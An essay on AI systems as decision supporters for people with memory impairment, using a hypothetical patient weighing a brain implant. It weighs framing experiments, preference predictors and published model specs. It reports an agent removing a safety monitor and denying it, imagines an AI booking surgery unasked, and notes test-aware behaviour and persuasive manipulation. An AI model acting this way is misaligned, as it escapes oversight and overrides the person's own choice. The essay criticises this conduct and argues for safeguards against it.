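If Irene still refuses, the AI tells the surgeon that she has decided against the implant. It records her reasons and keeps its own disagreement in a separate note that she can read. It tells her how long the offer stays open. Then it helps her live with her choice, perhaps with a diary of photographs from Lily's visits, and that help must not get worse because she rejected its advice. If the AI has grounds other than her disagreement with it to doubt that she understands the decision, it should tell her and ask a clinician to assess her.

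A yes needs as much care as a no. If Irene agrees in the fourth conversation, someone other than the AI should ask her again a few days later and discuss her earlier refusals with her. If she says "You decide" about dinner, the AI can choose, but if she says it about brain surgery, the AI can only say what it would choose and ask whether she accepts. It can't consent for her.

### Varying the framing, then the values

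A log shows what the AI told Irene, but not whether she would have chosen differently if it had presented things another way. An experiment could estimate how often the presentation changes the choice. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented to show how to interpret the results.

Researchers recruit 600 volunteers with memory problems like Irene's. A human interviewer records what each volunteer cares about before any of them talks to the AI. The researchers then sort the volunteers into 300 pairs, and everyone discusses the imaginary implant with the AI and makes a choice. In 100 pairs, both people have similar values and get the same framing. In another 100, they have similar values but get opposite framings. The AI gives both people the same facts, but it opens with the memories they might keep for one person and the risks of surgery for the other. In the last 100,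 both people get the same framing but have opposed values, so one mainly wants to remember and the other mainly wants to avoid operations.

| Pairs | Chose differently with system A | Chose differently with system B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar values, same framing | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Similar values, opposite framing | 14 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Opposed values, same framing | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

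Similar people sometimes choose differently for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the top row is the baseline to subtract from the others. With system A, changing the framing adds 4 differing pairs in 100 and changing the values adds 50, so people who use it choose mostly by what they care about. With system B, framing adds 35 and values add only 10, which means its users' choices depend mostly on the AI's framing.

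With 100 pairs in each group, chance could easily produce system A's four extra pairs. By the usual 95% margin of error, the true effect of framing could be anything from zero to about 13 in 100. A test of this size can detect the effect of system B's framing, but researchers would need many more volunteers to show that system A's framing has little effect.

An AI could clearly pass this test and still not be a supporter. Suppose a third system works out from the interview what each person would probably choose, then books or cancels the operation without asking. Its results would follow people's values closely and would not depend on framing, but the volunteers would have decided nothing. Like Ellen's obliging guardian, it would make a fitting decision that the person had no power to refuse. The test measures only part of authorship, so the checks on action and dismissal have to cover the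 person's authority to decide.

The test also treats the recorded values as given. After two years of daily conversation, an AI may have changed what Irene says she cares about, and her choices would then match the altered values. An early record kept by someone else would help reveal this, though people also change for good reasons. Researchers can vary only the framings they think of, so if both versions leave out the same option, the test won't show the effect of leaving it out. An average can hide a few people who give way every time. A system that can recognise a test may be more careful during it than in ordinary use.

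Failing to stay a supporter is not always serious. Someone who doesn't mind whether the photographs in her diary are arranged by date or by person loses nothing if she accepts whichever option the AI mentions first.

### Forecasts of what someone would choose

The system that books operations from an interview closely resembles a proposal in medical ethics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, proposes training a language model on an individual's material, such as emails, medical records and earlier treatment choices. If that person later lost the capacity to decide, the model would estimate which treatment they would have wanted. The predictor is meant to improve substituted judgment, as the title says, so it is a tool for substitutes.

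Earlier predictors relied on what similar patients tend to want. Critics objected that a good decision process does more than deliver the treatment the patient would have chosen. They said it should also recognise the patient's freedom to choose and use evidence she would have thought relevant. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler discuss these objections in *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (2022) and do not think they justify rejecting predictors. That seems right for an unconscious patient, because she can't exercise her freedom to choose, whoever decides, and an accurate forecast is better than a relative's bad guess. Personal data also answers part of the objection about evidence, since a patient's own emails are better evidence of her reasons than a survey of people her age.

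Some people have no relative to guess what they would want. In workshops on AI and resuscitation that Sim and colleagues ran in Singapore, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act as their proxy. Even a forecast of a patient's wishes would not settle the decision there, because doctors do not have to follow a patient's advance care plan and must consider the patient's best interests.

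Irene is awake and can refuse, so the critics' objection applies fully to her. Suppose 90% of patients like her would accept the implant. A predictor that answered "accept" for everybody would be right 90% of the time and wrong about everyone who would refuse. A personalised predictor might do better, but its mistakes would still matter most to patients who make unexpected choices. An AI supporter can use a forecast to choose a question to ask, such as whether Irene has considered Lily's visits. When she refuses the implant, it should conclude that the forecast was wrong.

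### One adviser for a million people

An AI supporter has faults that Ellen's sister doesn't. It may be more persuasive than anyone Irene knows, and it can discuss a subject indefinitely. Its developer, or a company that builds a product on it, can give it instructions that Irene never sees. For example, an implant manufacturer could offer clinics a free AI adviser for patients that always mentions surgery last when it lists risks and first when it lists hopes.

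Small faults in an AI supporter become large ones when it advises many people. If an AI advises a million people on a decision and its framing changes 2% of their choices, it has altered 20,000 decisions, though nobody reading a single conversation would notice. An equally biased sister affects one person. Human supporters' biases also differ, so one sister's fear of hospitals may offset another's faith in surgeons across a population, whereas a million copies of one AI system share the same bias.

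The same scale makes the AI easier to examine. An auditor with enough of its conversations could detect a 2% slant, which nobody could detect in Ruth because she has only one brother to support. A reviewer can also start the AI from the same point a thousand times, change one sentence and count the differences. Nobody could take Colin and Ruth back to the spring to see what would change if she described the steam trains more cheerfully. An AI supporter can also leave a record of every word.

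These advantages depend on who holds the records. Irene's log would include her fears, her family quarrels and her bad days, so a developer that kept it would know her better than her daughter does. Irene should control who reads it, and the independent reviewer should have access only for the review. The AI must also be unable to change the log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Reviewers should therefore not rely solely on an AI's own account of its conduct.

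It is less clear who is liable when things go wrong. If Irene agrees to the implant on the AI's advice and has a stroke, she can sue a careless surgeon. If the surgery was competent but the advice was slanted, she might have a claim against the clinic, the company that built the adviser or the developer of the underlying model, and each could blame the others. All three could also reply that the decision was hers because the AI only supported it. Ždanovič and Kubeková found that accessibility rules for AI are inadequate or missing in many countries, which leaves no legal framework for holding developers accountable for accessibility. They also report experts' concern that the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act overlook how particular systems affect disabled people. A contract could fill part of the gap by making whoever writes the adviser's instructions liable for any slant in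 them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers have published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both consider what to do when a user rejects good advice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it that way. On the same principle, Claude would recommend the implant to Irene and then help her refuse it.

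The passage leaves some doubt about how far this goes, because it lists autonomy as one of several things Claude is meant to balance, along with the user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards and long-term wellbeing. On Barclay's definition, a supporter treats a refusal as final and doesn't balance it against anything. Askell and colleagues warn against paternalism and want Claude to treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them, so they probably want Claude to defer in a case like Irene's. But a model that learned to weigh her refusal against her wellbeing would be a surrogate, even if a considerate one, and not a supporter.

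OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had already written of avoiding "steering users with an agenda" when it announced an earlier version in February 2025.

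The new version of the Model Spec comes close to the language of disability law. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, such as that they might regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This would rule out booking Irene's operation because the model predicts she would choose it. Mowshowitz says the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

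The Spec also has rules about memory, which matter a great deal to someone like Irene, who remembers little. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, the model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If Irene once said she was sick of forgetting things, the AI could not treat that as a standing wish for surgery. These rules match the requirement to label interpretations.

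The guidance matches less well on disclosure. The model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, but Irene has to think of asking. Mowshowitz summarizes the guidance as saying that the model should work such information in silently or naturally where possible. This does not suit Irene, who can't remember what she told the AI and so can't notice when it is using it, though it would suit someone who wants a restaurant suggestion without a preamble. KIberblick reports an exception for unclear or sensitive matters and costly actions, where the model should state its assumption or ask, and an operation on Irene's brain would surely qualify.

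Both companies leave room for instructions from businesses that build products on their models. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. OpenAI's model should approach questions objectively by default, but developers as well as users can ask for a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic asks Claude to respect "reasonable product decisions" by such businesses without requiring a justification. This is sensible for most software, such as a shop's assistant that recommends the shop's own shoes. It is less sensible when an implant manufacturer tells the model to be upbeat about surgery. The companies' other rules may prevent this, but a model that can't justify its framing to Irene fails the first criterion for being a supporter.

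Neither document could satisfy the requirement to answer to an outsider, because each company writes the rules, trains the model on them and decides what they mean. Both put great weight on human oversight, but mainly so that people can correct or stop a defective AI. Askell and colleagues say explicitly that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. Irene needs somebody who can stop the AI on her behalf. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", and the company has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. A chance to comment on the rules is good, but it doesn't give Irene someone to call when she needs the AI stopped.

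The companies concede that their models don't always behave as described. A hospital should therefore treat the documents as statements of intent and run the checks itself. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about hard cases. Irene's refusal would be a useful example to add, because the evidence about her wellbeing conflicts with her decision.

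### Whether a large gap in ability defeats every safeguard

An AI that reasons much better than Irene can choose, from thousands of true statements about the implant, the few that will persuade her. It can predict which order will work and which doubt she will raise. She won't notice, and a human reviewer reading the log will find only accurate sentences. According to this objection, her power to refuse is worthless because a capable enough AI can make sure she never wants to use it.

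Big differences in ability don't always have this effect. Irene's surgeon knows far more about brains than Irene does, and patients still refuse surgery. But the surgeon's advantage is mostly in knowledge, and she sees Irene for twenty minutes. The objection is about an adviser that talks to Irene every day and has an advantage in predicting and influencing her.

One way to avoid this collapse would be to count the AI as part of Irene's mind, so that its superior reasoning becomes hers. Some philosophers hold that a tool can become part of its user's thinking, and Caroline King argues that this view is fairer to people with learning disabilities. Her example is Dana, a student who plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a kind of structured diagram. King thinks it would be unfair to say that Dana can't do these things just because she needs the diagram. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023)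 reply in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* that a theory's kinder implications are a poor reason to accept it as a description of minds. They add that a user deserves credit for her skill in using a tool well, even if the tool is not part of her mind.

Their view fits Irene's case better. Dana's organiser makes no recommendations, whereas the AI's recommendation about the implant conflicts with Irene's own view. If the AI were part of her mind, she would simply be undecided, and nobody could object if the cleverer part of her mind prevailed. Treating the AI as a separate adviser leaves room for that objection. It also allows Irene some credit for using the AI well, for instance by asking it for the best argument against its own advice.

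The objection is strongest against safeguards that rely on somebody spotting a bad argument, and several of the requirements don't. A rule that the AI may raise the implant again only when something has changed limits Irene's exposure to arguments she can't assess. A surgeon who will operate only after another person has asked Irene and heard a yes doesn't need to judge the AI's arguments. The framing test doesn't require researchers to follow the AI's reasoning either. They only count choices, so they could catch a slant without understanding how it worked, provided they had thought to vary the right thing.

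These safeguards protect Irene's authority over the decision much better than her authorship of it. They can ensure that nothing happens without her agreement, but they can't rule out that an able adviser produced that agreement. It is still uncertain how easily AI can produce agreement in practice, because the experiments so far have had mixed results and did not focus on people like her. A more capable system that set out to persuade her could be far more effective.

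The gap therefore makes a patient's acceptance much harder to trust than a refusal. If Irene refuses an implant that a highly persuasive AI has recommended, the decision is very probably her own, even if it is unwise. If she accepts, it is hard to tell how much of the decision was hers. Doctors tend to question patients most closely when they refuse treatment, but with an AI adviser they should question patients most closely when they agree with it, especially if the result is permanent. For such decisions, a hospital could have the AI explain the options and withhold its recommendation unless Irene asks for one. She would miss some good advice if she didn't ask.
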